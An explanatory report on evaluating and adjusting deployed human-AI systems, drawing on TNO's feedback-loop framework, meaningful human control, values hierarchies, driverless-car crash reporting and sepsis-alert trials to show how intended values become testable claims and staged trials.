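# Evaluating and adjusting human-AI systems in use: methods and limits

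## What a human-AI system is and how it is evaluated in use

Evaluation in use tests whether a deployed AI system, together with the people who run, follow or overrule it, does what its owners intended. It includes changing the system when the evidence supports a change, and checking that the change helped. It is needed in hospitals, welfare offices and armed forces, and on public roads.

In *A Socio-Technical Feedback Loop for Responsible Military AI Life-Cycles*, from the Dutch research organisation TNO, Heijnen, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues imagine a military base in a city that has been under attack for months. The attackers disguise cars full of explosives as ordinary traffic and accelerate as they near the gate. Guards have very little time to respond, even when they recognise an attack. The base commander therefore authorises RivalReveal, a set of remotely activated rapid-fire guns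 that can stop a light vehicle. Once a human guard gives the order, the guns can fire automatically inside a preset target zone. The site is cramped, so the base's own staff cannot always keep out of that zone. The guns may hit bystanders, and the guard may mistake a civilian for an attacker or the reverse.

Suppose the manufacturer tests the guns on a range and they hit the marked vehicle every time. The commander learns that the guns aim well, but learns little about how the base will perform. Whether a bystander dies also depends on who is walking through the zone, and a guard has only seconds to judge whether a car is hostile. Perfect aim even removes a margin for error, because the guns will hit the target just as reliably when the guard is mistaken. As a hypothetical example, if 300 civilian cars pass the gate each day and the guard wrongly judges one in 10,000 to be hostile, the guns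 will fire on an innocent driver about once a month, however accurate they are. Testing the guard alone would not be enough either, because someone who does well with photographs in a classroom may do worse beside a machine that has been right all week.

Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025), in *The Missing Variable*, find that existing risk evaluation methods fail to account for how human, technical and organisational parts interact when AI assists the operators of safety-critical systems. Dorsey, Assaad and colleagues, in *Bridging Understandings of the Military AI Lifecycle*, likewise trace many of the most serious risks of military AI to interactions between technology, people and institutions.

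Evaluation should judge the human-AI system as a whole: the AI, the people who use or supervise it, and the rules and equipment around them. Heijnen and colleagues define the system more narrowly, as the humans and AI agents that work toward a shared goal during operation, and call the larger whole a socio-technical system. The wider definition suits evaluation better because the cheapest way to protect a bystander may be to change the surrounding equipment, for example by adding a fence. Intended values are what the system should achieve and respect, such as safety, fairness or the lawful use of force. They belong to particular people at a particular time and can change.

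Evaluation compares the whole system's behavior with those values. It goes further than verification, in which engineers check that a system meets its written specification, because the specification may be wrong. Feedback is information from the system's operation that reaches someone able to act on it. Adjustment is any change that person then makes to the software, the guard's training, the rules of use or the position of the fence.

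### The loop from governance to operation

TNO's researchers organise this work as a set of nested cycles called the socio-technical feedback (SOTEF) loop. Elands, Heijnen and Werkhoven (2023) described an early version in *Operationalization of meaningful human control for military AI*, using a counter-drone system as their example. Heijnen and colleagues revised the loop the following year and applied it to the gun.

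The outermost cycle, governance, is also the slowest. Legislators, policymakers and bodies such as NATO set the laws and principles that bind every later choice. For the gun, this means a legal review before the base puts it into service, and it could also mean a complete ban on such weapons in cities. Heijnen and colleagues think that the methods at this level are proven but poorly used. Committees and debates are often one-off, and experience with actual systems informs them haphazardly, when public events draw attention to it.

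Within those limits, a design team divides tasks and responsibilities between the guard and the gun, and turns values into requirements that an engineer can build to. A programmer cannot implement "safety" until someone has specified what counts as a dangerous situation and how the machine could recognise one. The gun's requirements cover the operator's interface and what the weapon does automatically when one of its parts fails.

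Development turns the requirements into a working system, which includes trained guards and a supporting organisation as well as software. The danger at this stage is that a developer may fill a gap in the requirements with personal judgement. For example, Heijnen and colleagues list choosing pictures of representative "hostile vehicles" to train the AI as one development task. If the design team has not defined what makes a vehicle hostile, whoever collects the pictures will decide, and perhaps nobody will notice.

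Operation is the innermost cycle. Before anyone acts, people decide whether to use the AI on this occasion and then configure it by setting the constraints and goals for the mission. Methods for configuration are still lacking. The paper also sorts methods of control by how long they take to affect the system's behaviour: more than a day, between ten seconds and a day, or less than ten seconds. Every method it lists for governance, design and development is in the slowest group. Those methods are useless once a car is accelerating toward the gate, so most of the control that people will have over the shot must be in place before the car appears.

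Each larger cycle sets limits for the smaller ones inside it, and what people learn in the smaller cycles informs the larger ones. For example, guards may notice that delivery vans often speed up just before the gate. They can warn one another when the shift changes, and developers can add such vans to the training pictures. If vans are still mistaken for attackers, designers can require a barrier that slows every car. If no arrangement distinguishes vans from attackers in time, those in charge of governance have to ask whether their principles allow the gun in a city at all.

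Elands and colleagues also describe how a formal body, probably the government, picks a team with a mandate to decide. The team might include lawyers, legislators, ethicists, soldiers, engineers and campaigners. It assesses the risk of unintentional harm, defines goals and values, and chooses how to represent them for the machine. A set of rules may be enough for a predictable weapon in a bounded setting, while a complex setting with little time to decide may require a mathematical model of harm. The team then tests the arrangement in many situations, for instance in simulation, and approves it for use subject to a periodic check. No institution yet exists that could judge whether such a team represents everyone it should.

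Much of this is familiar from value-sensitive design, in which designers identify the values at stake in a technology and build them in from the start. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, argue that ethical aims should shape a technology while they can still make a difference, rather than be debated after it is in place. The SOTEF loop keeps value-sensitive design as one method within the design cycle. It adds feedback from operation to design and gives regulators and manufacturers a role throughout the system's life. These additions matter because circumstances and values both change, so a system that suited them at launch can stop suiting them even if nobody has modified it.

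It is not yet known whether the loop works. In 2023 Elands and colleagues called it "still heavily under research", and Heijnen and colleagues were still adapting it to realistic cases. They assume that combining several methods will align a system better than using one, but neither publication reports a trial comparing systems run with and without the loop. They acknowledge that stakeholders may lack time and money or want to protect their independence, and that people find it hard to put their values into words. Dorsey and colleagues warn that any lifecycle framework that names the stages without specifying real means of oversight can make harmful uses appear responsibly governed.

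### Meaningful human control

The loop is meant to secure meaningful human control, a requirement that came out of the debate on autonomous weapons. Under this requirement, people must stay in control of an AI system's actions and morally responsible for them. In 2023 Elands and colleagues found no international consensus on a definition. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), states meeting in Geneva in November 2026 failed to agree to negotiate a binding treaty. Experts will draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will then decide its legal form. The International Committee of the Red Cross still wants binding rules that preserve meaningful human control.

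TNO builds on the philosophical account of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, who propose two necessary conditions for human control, tracking and tracing. They argue that having a human "in the loop" is not enough. For example, a guard who presses a button by reflex whenever a lamp lights is in the loop but controls very little.

A system meets the tracking condition if its behaviour responds to the moral reasons of the relevant people and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The idea comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. For example, a weapon system tracks whether children are present at a target if, across a wide range of circumstances, it would report them if they were there and would not report them if they were absent. To meet the condition, it must also change its conduct when the children's presence gives its commanders a reason to hold fire. An image classifier that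 learned to tell wolves from huskies shows how a system can fail the condition even though it labelled every new picture correctly. The classifier relied on the snow in the background of most of the wolf photographs, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

Tracking concerns what the system *would* do in cases that have not come up, so a clean record cannot establish it. Guns that have stopped ten attackers and no civilians might be responding to signs of an attack, or merely to speed. To find out which, evaluators have to look for cases where speed and signs of an attack don't occur together, such as a civilian driving fast.

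The account allows the relevant reasons to be those of designers, commanders and legislators as well as the operator. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), which applies the two conditions to AI agents, points out that a system can track the reasons closest to it perfectly and still fail to track more distant ones. For example, the gun may fire exactly as the guard orders even though the order defeats the purpose of the law. Control also does not guarantee good conduct. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack. The commander has meaningful control over the weapon and is therefore culpable.

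The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system be able to understand both what it can do and what effects it may have, and also that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects. The same person must meet both demands. In one example, the programmers know the gun's limits but assume that the commanders will answer for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overrate the gun because they lack training. Nobody satisfies the condition, even though nobody intends any misuse. An evaluator needs interviews and exercises to learn what the commanders believe the gun can do, because its logs don't record this.

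The account is also relevant to the gun's automatic mode. Some critics of autonomous weapons hold that a human must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Others reply that a commander who follows NATO's targeting procedures keeps enough control without this. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that control can work at a distance, but they doubt that present procedures ensure it, because a commander would have to understand so much about the weapon, including how well its software resists tampering and how its operators are trained.

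Methods for measuring this are still new. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, put 24 drivers in a simulator with steering automation that headed for a motorcyclist without warning in every automated run. Only the driver could prevent a crash, so a test of the automation alone would have ended in one each time. In one mode, the driver and the automation both applied force to the wheel at the same time. In the other, a slight turning force from the driver switched the automation off until the driver eased up. After each run, the drivers rated, among other things, how much control they had felt and whether the car had understood their intentions. The more the driver's steering conflicted with the automation's, the less the driver felt that the car had understood their intentions.

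The authors treat the result as preliminary evidence for their method, since the participants were all aged 23 to 36 and came from one university community. The experimenters had also warned participants that the automation might fail, whereas a driver who has come to trust it over months of good service does not have failure in mind. The ratings measure only how much control participants felt they had, and a person can feel in control without being in control.

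### Older practice and the order of the work

Other fields were monitoring their products in use long before AI, often because of a disaster. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same crash at the same place. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no accepted channel for spreading the warning across the industry, according to NASA's *From There to Here, With Your Support* (1996). The US aviation regulator responded with a confidential, non-punitive reporting scheme and asked NASA, as a neutral party, to run it. The scheme has received over two million reports since 1976, according to NASA's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*. Britain has collected reports of suspected side effects of medicines since 1964, after the thalidomide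 disaster, according to *Yellow Card Scheme looks to the future at 50th anniversary forum*, a notice from the MHRA, its medicines regulator. In the United States, firms have had to report malfunctions, serious injuries and deaths that they learn are linked to their medical devices since December 1984, according to the FDA's *Medical Device Reporting Regulation History*. Software companies contributed the practice of releasing changes cautiously. Google's *Canarying Releases* describes applying a change to part of a service for a limited time and evaluating it before going further. Software companies also review failures without blaming individuals, because people who fear punishment hide problems. Google's *Postmortem Culture* traces these blameless reviews to healthcare and avionics.

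Dorsey and colleagues want the same kind of feedback for military AI. But people can report only the errors they notice, and a clerk who follows a wrong recommendation may never find out it was wrong, whereas a pilot who nearly hits a mountain may well know it. Reporting therefore has to be combined with other kinds of evidence.

For the gun and its guard, the work would run roughly as follows. The base states its values as claims that evidence could refute, such as a ceiling on how often the guns fire at a vehicle that was not attacking. It then runs the AI on the real traffic at the gate, with the guns disabled and the output hidden from the guards. Once the guards start to use the system, the base measures whether they do better with it than they did without it. The base has to keep monitoring after that, because traffic changes and attackers adapt. It also collects reports of near misses,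 occasions when a guard overruled the machine, and complaints from the street, which the figures leave out. When something goes wrong, investigators look for the cause before anyone makes changes, since retraining the AI will not help if the problem is a badly placed footpath. The base then makes the change and checks, against the claims it wrote at the start, that the fault is gone and that the change has not caused a new one.

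## Stating the intended values as claims that can be tested

The base first had to write down its values as claims that evidence could refute. "The guns are safe" and "our AI keeps patients safe" can't be tested until someone decides which harms count, how many are too many, and what to compare that number with.

### From a value to a threshold

Designers can make these decisions in order using Ibo van de Poel's values hierarchy, which has three levels (*Design for values*, 2024). Values describe in general terms what is morally desirable. Norms specify what respecting a value means in a particular setting. Design requirements turn the norms into something an engineer can build and an inspector can check.

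The Delft Design for Values Institute's *From Vague Social / Ethical Values to Concrete Design Requirements* (2018) gives the example of housing for hens. The value is animal welfare, and one norm is that a hen should have enough living space. The requirements are at least 450 square centimetres of floor per hen and a height of 40 centimetres over at least 65% of the area. A designer can also work from requirements back to values by asking what each requirement is for, which can reveal values that nobody had stated.

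The same word can lead to different requirements, so people have to settle what a value means before they specify it. Van de Poel describes three conceptions of privacy and what each would mean for a health app. If privacy is secrecy, the app should collect as little data as possible and delete it after a while. If privacy is control, the app may collect more, but users must be able to decide who sees what and to change their minds. If privacy means that information flows only where appropriate, for example to a patient's doctor but not to their employer, the app has to regulate those flows. An app could pass every test written for one conception and fail the tests for another.

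Evaluation in use needs two further levels, indicators and thresholds. An indicator is an observable quantity that stands for an intended value. A threshold is the reading of the indicator at which someone has agreed to act.

A hypothetical hospital admits 10,000 patients a month, 200 of whom deteriorate dangerously on the ward. An AI reads each patient's pulse, blood pressure and laboratory results and alerts a nurse, at most once per patient, when it predicts that the patient will deteriorate. Each month it catches 160 of the 200 and raises 980 false alarms among the other 9,800 patients. The nurses therefore receive 1,140 alarms, of which 14% are true.

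The value here is patient safety. A norm might be that staff reach a deteriorating patient while treatment can still help, and a requirement might be that a nurse examines the patient within 30 minutes of an alarm. A suitable indicator is the share of deteriorating patients whom a nurse or doctor examines in time. If the hospital agrees to act when that share falls below 70%, it has a testable claim.

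### Whether the indicator measures the value

An indicator has construct validity if it measures what it is supposed to stand for. The term comes from psychological testing, where researchers try to measure things they cannot observe directly, such as intelligence. Safety and fairness cannot be observed directly either, so the link between an indicator and the value it stands for is an assumption that needs its own evidence.

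A cage can give each hen exactly 450 square centimetres and still make her miserable. Someone who takes welfare to mean how the animals feel might measure stress instead of floor space. When Van de Poel lectured on this example, the audience asked whether a person who cares about hens should be designing a battery cage at all. He agreed that the question matters morally but said that his approach does not cover it. A neat hierarchy is therefore not evidence that the project was a good idea.

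The alert sounds for 80% of the hospital's deteriorating patients. This figure describes only the software, though it is the most tempting indicator because the software records it automatically. If nobody answers the alarm, the patient is no better off than if the AI had missed them. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) recommends writing down the "linking mechanism", the path by which a system's behaviour leads through its users to an outcome. In the paper's example, a hiring tool influences recruiters through its scores and through the order in which it lists applications, since busy recruiters may simply start at the top. In the hospital, a nurse has to notice the alarm, walk to the bed, examine the patient and call a doctor, and the alert can fail to help at any of these steps.

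Good care can also distort the indicator by making the AI look less accurate. Suppose the hospital counts a patient as deteriorating only if they have a cardiac arrest, move to intensive care or die. If a nurse answers an alarm and prevents an arrest, the records contain an alarm but no deterioration, so the alarm looks false. The hospital could instead ask doctors to judge from the notes whether each patient had been heading for one of these outcomes, even if staff prevented it. This takes more work and relies on human judgement, but the resulting figure is closer to what the hospital cares about.

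### Data that look like comparisons

Organisations often start from the data they already have. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) argues that this leads people to treat records kept for monitoring or legal compliance as if someone had designed them to compare systems. The paper proposes an "evaluation contract", which states the assumptions under which certain data would support a certain claim. The evaluator starts with the claim, or the decision that depends on it, and then works out what evidence it needs. The contract guards against five mismatches between data and claim, which the paper illustrates with two American sources on driverless cars.

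California required companies that tested such cars on its roads to report "disengagements" every year. These are occasions when a safety driver took control because of a technical failure or some other concern. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, collects national data under its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, which it issued in 2021 to find safety defects. Named companies must report certain crashes if automation was in use within 30 seconds of the crash. The order covers driverless systems and driver assistance that a human must supervise.

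**Construct mismatch** occurs when the recorded event is not the quality in question. A company that tells its test drivers to take over at the slightest doubt will report more disengagements than a reckless one, and may well be safer. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) warns that the state did not design the disengagement reports for comparing companies. New rules ended these reports on April 28, 2026, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Companies now report system failures, cars that get stuck in traffic lanes and, during testing, hard braking. A braking event counts if the car slows by at least 3 metres per second while decelerating at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a road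 with a limit of 35 mph or more. This definition is precise enough for everyone to count in the same way, but fewer braking events need not mean a safer car, because braking hard is the right response when a child is in the way.

**Exposure mismatch** concerns how often an event could have happened, measured for example in miles driven or patients seen. NHTSA does not require companies to report how many cars they run or how far the cars travel. The Assembly's briefing gives 1,352 reported crashes for California, 435 for Arizona and 237 for Texas, and reasonably concludes that driverless cars operate mainly in those three states. The counts alone don't show that the cars drive worst in California. The state's new rules require companies to report total miles, which will help.

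**Domain mismatch** occurs when the data come from a different operating domain (the places, users and conditions for which the system is approved). A company that tests in crowded city centres will have more trouble than one that tests in quiet suburbs, even if its cars are just as good. The disengagement reports also left out private roads, other states, simulations and everything done under a deployment permit, which a company needs to charge passengers. By September 2025, Waymo was providing more than a million passenger trips a month in California, so the reports did not cover most of the driverless rides the public was taking.

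**Capture mismatch** comes from how events get into the records. Some cars transmit crash data almost at once, while the maker of a simpler driver-assistance system may hear of a crash only if the owner complains. NHTSA warns that a company may report more crashes simply because it learns of more of them. In June 2025, NHTSA also added a minimum level of property damage for reporting less severe driverless crashes, so a drop in reports after that date would not show that the cars had improved.

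A fair comparison can take a lot of work. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) began with 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They then excluded incidents that were not really crashes, happened off public roads or involved a human driving, along with two whose descriptions were too incomplete to use, which left 736.

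Even those could not be compared with police records of human crashes, because people don't call the police about every scrape. About half of all crashes go unreported, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The three researchers therefore read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident. Only 22% of the incidents met that standard. The figure was 35% for Cruise, which has since closed its robotaxi service, and 18–19% for the other companies, so a Cruise crash in the raw data was about twice as likely to meet it. Teoh and colleagues say that reading descriptions one by one will be unsustainable as fleets grow.

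**Governance mismatch** concerns who controls the data, who chooses what the system is compared against (here, human drivers on the same kinds of road), and whether outsiders can check the result. Among the companies in the study, only Waymo published its driverless mileage, so Teoh and colleagues could calculate a crash rate for Waymo but not for its competitors. Waymo's rate was lower than that of human drivers. Companies may also ask NHTSA to keep confidential the description of a crash and whether the car was inside its operating domain. IIHS (2026) wrote to the regulator asking for compulsory monthly reporting of mileage by location and an end to the redaction of entire descriptions.

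The records are still useful for NHTSA's purpose, which was to get prompt notice of possible defects. A single alarming crash report can provide that notice without mileage data. The evaluation contract is still only a proposal. Lin and colleagues have not tried it on a real evaluation, and they leave open how well it will transfer to other fields.

### Three claims for the hospital

The hospital can use the same five headings to write its claims. All the figures below are invented.

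| Intended value | Indicator | Exposure | Comparator | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Share of deteriorating patients examined in time | 200 deteriorating patients a month | Same wards in the year before the alert: 60% | At least 70% |
| Workload | Staff hours spent checking alarms | 10,000 admissions a month | The paper warning score that the alert replaced: 200 hours | At most 200 hours |
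| Equal treatment | Gap between older and younger patients in the share examined in time | All deteriorating patients in each group over a year | The other age group on the same wards | At most 5 percentage points |

The operating domain is the adult wards, day and night, except intensive care and maternity. To deal with capture, the doctors who judge whether a patient was deteriorating should not know whether an alarm sounded. For governance, the hospital must state who does the calculations and who may check them.

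A threshold of 70% means reaching 140 patients a month in time. The alert catches 160, so staff could leave one true alarm in eight unanswered and still meet the target, even if they found none of the 40 patients the AI missed. The workload claim has a smaller margin. If each alarm takes ten minutes to check, 1,140 alarms take 190 hours, about 163 of them spent on false alarms. Just over 60 extra alarms a month would exceed the limit.

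The hospital has to test the claims together, because it could meet the workload claim by switching the alert off and catch every deteriorating patient by sounding an alarm for all patients.

### When the values conflict

Suppose the supplier can make the alert more sensitive, so that it catches 180 patients instead of 160 but doubles the false alarms to 1,960. The nurses would then have 1,000 more alarms to check. They would spend about eight hours checking alarms for each additional patient caught, and those hours would come out of the care of other patients.

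Van de Poel lists four ways of handling a conflict between values. One is to put the values on a common scale and choose the design with the best total, as in cost-benefit analysis. Here that would mean deciding how many nurses' hours a missed patient is worth, which many people would refuse to do. Another is to set a minimum for each value and accept any design that meets them all. The table uses this method. A third is to specify a value differently. For instance, if interruptions harm care more than lost hours do, the hospital should limit interruptions.

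The remaining option is to invent something that avoids the conflict. Amsterdam Economic Board's *Value hierarchy* retells Van de Poel's example of the Oosterschelde, a sea inlet in the Netherlands. The original plan was to dam it to protect the land from flooding. Fishermen, water sports enthusiasts and environmental organisations objected because the saltwater ecosystem would have disappeared. Engineers then designed a barrier that closes only in severe weather. The hospital's equivalent might be a small team that answers alarms on all the wards so that ward nurses can keep working.

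Some conflicts between measures of fairness have no such solution, because they follow from arithmetic. Suppose half of the hospital's patients are older and half younger, and 3% of the older patients deteriorate, compared with 1% of the younger ones.

| | Older patients | Younger patients |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions a month | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Deteriorate | 150 | 50 |
| True alarms | 120 (80% of those who deteriorate) | 40 (80%) |
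| False alarms | 485 (10% of those who don't) | 495 (10%) |
| Share of alarms that are true | 20% | 7% |

The alert catches the same share of deteriorating patients in the older and younger groups, and it raises false alarms for the same share of patients who are not deteriorating. It is fair by those two measures, but an alarm is correct about one time in five for older patients and about one time in thirteen for younger ones.

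The reason is that the odds of an alarm being true equal the odds of deterioration in the group multiplied by the ratio of the two alarm rates:

odds that an alarm is true = (deteriorate ÷ don't deteriorate) × (share caught ÷ share falsely alarmed)

The first factor is 150 ÷ 4,850 for older patients and 50 ÷ 4,950 for younger ones. The second is 80 ÷ 10 = 8 for both groups, so the answers must differ. As long as an alert catches some patients and raises some false alarms, all three measures can be equal only if both groups deteriorate at the same rate. The hospital could set the alert to require stronger signs of trouble for younger patients. A larger share of their alarms would then be true, but the alert would miss more younger patients who needed help.

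Someone therefore has to choose which measure matters most, as Amsterdam had to when it built a model to screen welfare applications. In the hospital, a missed case can lead to a patient's death while a false alarm takes up ten minutes, which is a good reason to put equal detection first. But nurses who learn that alarms for younger patients are nearly always wrong may start to answer them more slowly. Younger patients would then get worse care even though the alert detects deterioration equally well in both groups. Holmes and colleagues raise a similar concern, that it is unclear whether fairness measures calculated on a model reliably reflect who benefits and who bears the burden in practice. The hospital's claim is therefore about which patients staff examine in time. Testing it takes a year of data, because only 50 younger patients deteriorate each month, and in a single month two or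 three of them could account for the whole five-point gap.

### Helping people say what they value

Few people have a ready view on which of these measures should be equal. Heijnen and colleagues explain that people often judge right and wrong implicitly, more from emotion than from conscious reasoning, and that their judgements vary with the situation and their role. They suggest that scenarios, short written cases and virtual-reality simulations might help people notice what they care about.

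The hospital could describe a night shift to its nurses. At 4 a.m., one nurse is free when alarms sound at once for an 80-year-old and a 30-year-old. Which patient does the nurse see first, and would it matter that alarms for younger patients are usually wrong? The hospital would learn more about fairness from the answers than from asking the nurses whether they support equality, which they surely do. But people may choose differently in a calm discussion than they would at 4 a.m., and Heijnen and colleagues offer the technique as a possibility that still needs testing.

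Holmes and colleagues start from the worries that people already have. In their example, a railway company wants to use AI to screen job applicants. A manager asks whether the tool saves time or creates rework, and the evaluators turn this into a construct, productivity, and look for indicators of it. They turn the question of whether the tool shifts liability onto frontline workers into a second construct, accountability. Language models can help by summarising policies and logs, but evaluators usually learn about informal workarounds and time pressure only by talking to the people involved. Policy documents are unlikely to raise a question that a nurse might ask, such as "Will I get the blame if I ignore an alarm and it turns out to be real?"

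Evaluators should examine the values people state before adopting them. Van de Poel points out that some people think it important to treat others differently because of their race or gender, which does not make it right. He suggests that stakeholders examine the proposed values together. They can accept the same limit without agreeing on everything. For example, a union representative may accept the limit of 200 hours to protect the nurses, and a finance director may accept it to protect the budget. If they can't agree, each can draw a values hierarchy, and comparing the two will show whether they disagree about what fairness means or only about a number.

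The result of a negotiation may also mostly reflect the wishes of the powerful. Van de Poel warns that the strongest parties can accept a compromise that neglects marginalised groups and future generations. The patients who will deteriorate next year can't attend the hospital's meeting, so someone has to speak for them.

### Who sets the thresholds, and when

Thresholds determine who bears which risks, so developers should not set them alone. Holmes and colleagues would involve the people who decide whether to deploy the system, those who will use the findings, be accountable for them or be affected by them, and those who stand to gain or lose from the choice of criteria. For the hospital, this means managers, doctors, nurses and representatives of older and younger patients. The supplier should explain what the AI can achieve, but it has an interest in thresholds its product will pass. The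 clinical director, or someone else with the authority to switch the alert off, should sign the final version.

Those evaluating a hospital's deterioration alert should set the thresholds before the results arrive, because afterwards everyone will know which threshold suits them. If 14% of alarms turn out to be true, the supplier can propose a minimum of 10% and the exhausted nurses 20%, and both will sound reasonable. Fairness measures leave even more room for this. A hospital that chooses its measure afterwards can report that the alert detects deterioration equally well in two groups of patients and leave out how often its alarms are wrong in each group.

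Lin and colleagues point out a practical reason as well: information about exposure and operating conditions may be impossible to recover if nobody collected it from the start. If the hospital introduces the alert without first measuring what share of deteriorating patients its staff reach in time, it will never have the 60% figure it needs for comparison.

Nobody knows in advance what is achievable, so a threshold based on guesswork could lead the hospital to reject a useful system or accept a poor one. The hospital can reduce this risk by using old records or a trial to choose provisional figures, then finalizing them before it collects the data it will use to judge the system.

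The hospital may still need to change its thresholds later, since values shift once people have lived with a technology. Van de Poel gives the example of Google Glass, glasses with a built-in camera. People felt that it invaded their privacy even when it was not recording, so designers had to consider privacy in physical space as well as data privacy. When the hospital changes a threshold, it should record the date and the reason, and apply the new figure only to data it collects afterwards. If it decides in June that 190 hours of checking is too much, it can lower the limit from July, but May's result still counts as a pass.

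## Trials on live cases before anyone relies on the system

Once the hospital has written its claims, a careful way to test them is in four stages, because switching the alert on in every ward at once could harm patients if the claims are wrong. The hospital replays the AI on past cases, runs it silently on live ones, lets a few staff use it in a pilot, and then releases it gradually to everyone else. Each stage exposes more people to the system's mistakes, so the hospital should decide beforehand which results would make it stop.

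### Replay on past cases

In a replay, evaluators run the AI on old records and compare its output with what happened to the patients. They have to withhold everything that staff recorded after each prediction, and they need records that the developer did not use for training. A replay puts no patient at risk, and its results can be enough to end a project. The hospital's staff already reach 120 of 200 deteriorating patients in time each month. Suppose the replay shows that the alert would have given useful warning for only ten of the other 80. Even if nurses answered every alarm at once, they would reach 130 patients, short of the target of 140.

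Hospitals have often skipped this step. Epic Systems, an American supplier of medical records software, released a model in 2018 to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In 2021 Andrew Wong and others published an external validation, a test by people outside the company that compared the model's scores during each hospital stay with whether the patient developed sepsis. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) gives the validation's main results. The model's AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis above a randomly chosen patient without it, was 0.63. Guessing would give 0.5. With the alert set to sound at a score of 6 out of 100, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were right, or about seven false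 alarms for every true one.

A later study by Kamran and others, which Dutta and colleagues also describe, counted only predictions the model made before doctors began treatment. The model's AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. The model used antibiotics as an input, so part of its apparent accuracy probably came from doctors who already suspected sepsis. A replay that ignores the timing of predictions can therefore overstate how much a model adds to what staff already know.

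Old records also depend on past judgements. A welfare office finds out that an application was wrong only if someone investigated it, so its files contain little evidence about people nobody suspected. Replaying old cases also cannot show whether the data will reach the AI in time on a working day.

### The silent trial

In a silent trial, the AI runs on live cases, but the staff making decisions don't see its output. This tests it on current patients, with late laboratory results and missing values. Because staff don't see the predictions, evaluators can compare them with patient outcomes that the AI didn't influence.

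Dutta and colleagues ran such a trial of the second version of Epic's model, released in 2022. Between March and August 2024, the model scored every adult patient in the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, a health system in the north-eastern United States, every 15 minutes. The software stored the scores without showing them to clinicians. Across 198,494 hospital visits, the AUROC was 0.89, far better than the first version's. At the setting that best balanced missed cases against false alarms, the model caught 82% of sepsis cases, typically 3.4 hours before onset. But it flagged about 42,000 visits, of which some 4,800 involved sepsis.

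The trial's results also depended on how sepsis was defined. The same visits contained 5,832 cases under a definition common in research, 3,881 under one for public health surveillance and 2,366 under one for hospital quality reporting. The AUROC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 depending on the definition, so the hospital has to choose a definition in advance, just as it chooses its thresholds in advance.

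A silent trial cannot show how people will respond. Nurses who saw the 42,000 flags might examine patients sooner, or they might learn to ignore the screen. Dutta and colleagues warn that good statistics in a silent trial do not necessarily mean that patients benefit. They know of only one study suggesting that Epic's model improved outcomes. It compared deaths before and after a hospital introduced the alert. But staff may have become more aware of sepsis and recorded milder cases, which would lower the death rate by itself.

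The hospital should stop after the silent trial if performance on live data falls short of the levels it set, or if most of the correct alarms come after a doctor has already acted. It also needs to run the trial early, because it may not be possible later. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version at four US health systems where clinicians were already receiving the alerts. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to test both versions silently, but the hospitals had come to depend on the alerts for clinical care. An alert can prompt a doctor to order blood cultures and antibiotics, and those orders are part of the definition of sepsis, so the alert may help create the case that confirms it. Sepsis rates did not change noticeably, which makes a large distortion less likely.

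### Configuring the system for a site

TNO's researchers found a gap between development and use, when people configure a system for a particular mission. The same gap exists in hospitals. All four health systems in the study by Wong and colleagues had adjusted the second version of Epic's sepsis model using their own historical data. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan would have had to set the alert at a score of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Georgia at 37. Michigan would have missed many more cases at Emory's setting, while using Michigan's setting at Emory would have given staff there many more alarms.

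Performance also varied by site. Across 227,091 hospital visits, the AUROC ranged from 0.82 at Michigan to 0.92 at MetroHealth, a Cleveland hospital that serves many poorer patients. The new version beat the old one at every site, but only 13% to 26% of its alerts were correct at the 60% setting. It also could not give reliable predictions during a patient's first hour without a blood count. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases had begun by then, so no alert setting could have caught them in time. The AI's usefulness therefore depends partly on how quickly a hospital's laboratory works.

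A supplier's test results apply to the system as another site configured it. The hospital should choose its own settings by replaying earlier cases, then keep them fixed during the silent trial, as Dutta and colleagues did. This is harder for small sites, which have fewer cases to replay. Mass General Brigham trained its local version on about 250,000 earlier visits, but its two smallest hospitals together had only 102 sepsis cases during the trial. A military unit preparing for a new mission may have no earlier cases.

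### Testing people's responses away from live cases

Giving people realistic tasks is one way to learn how they will respond before any patient or applicant is affected. In *Reality Check*, Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) argue that benchmarks, the standard test sets for AI models, measure immediate outputs but miss how people interpret and act on them. They call for more field testing, which means observing people as they use AI in ordinary conditions.

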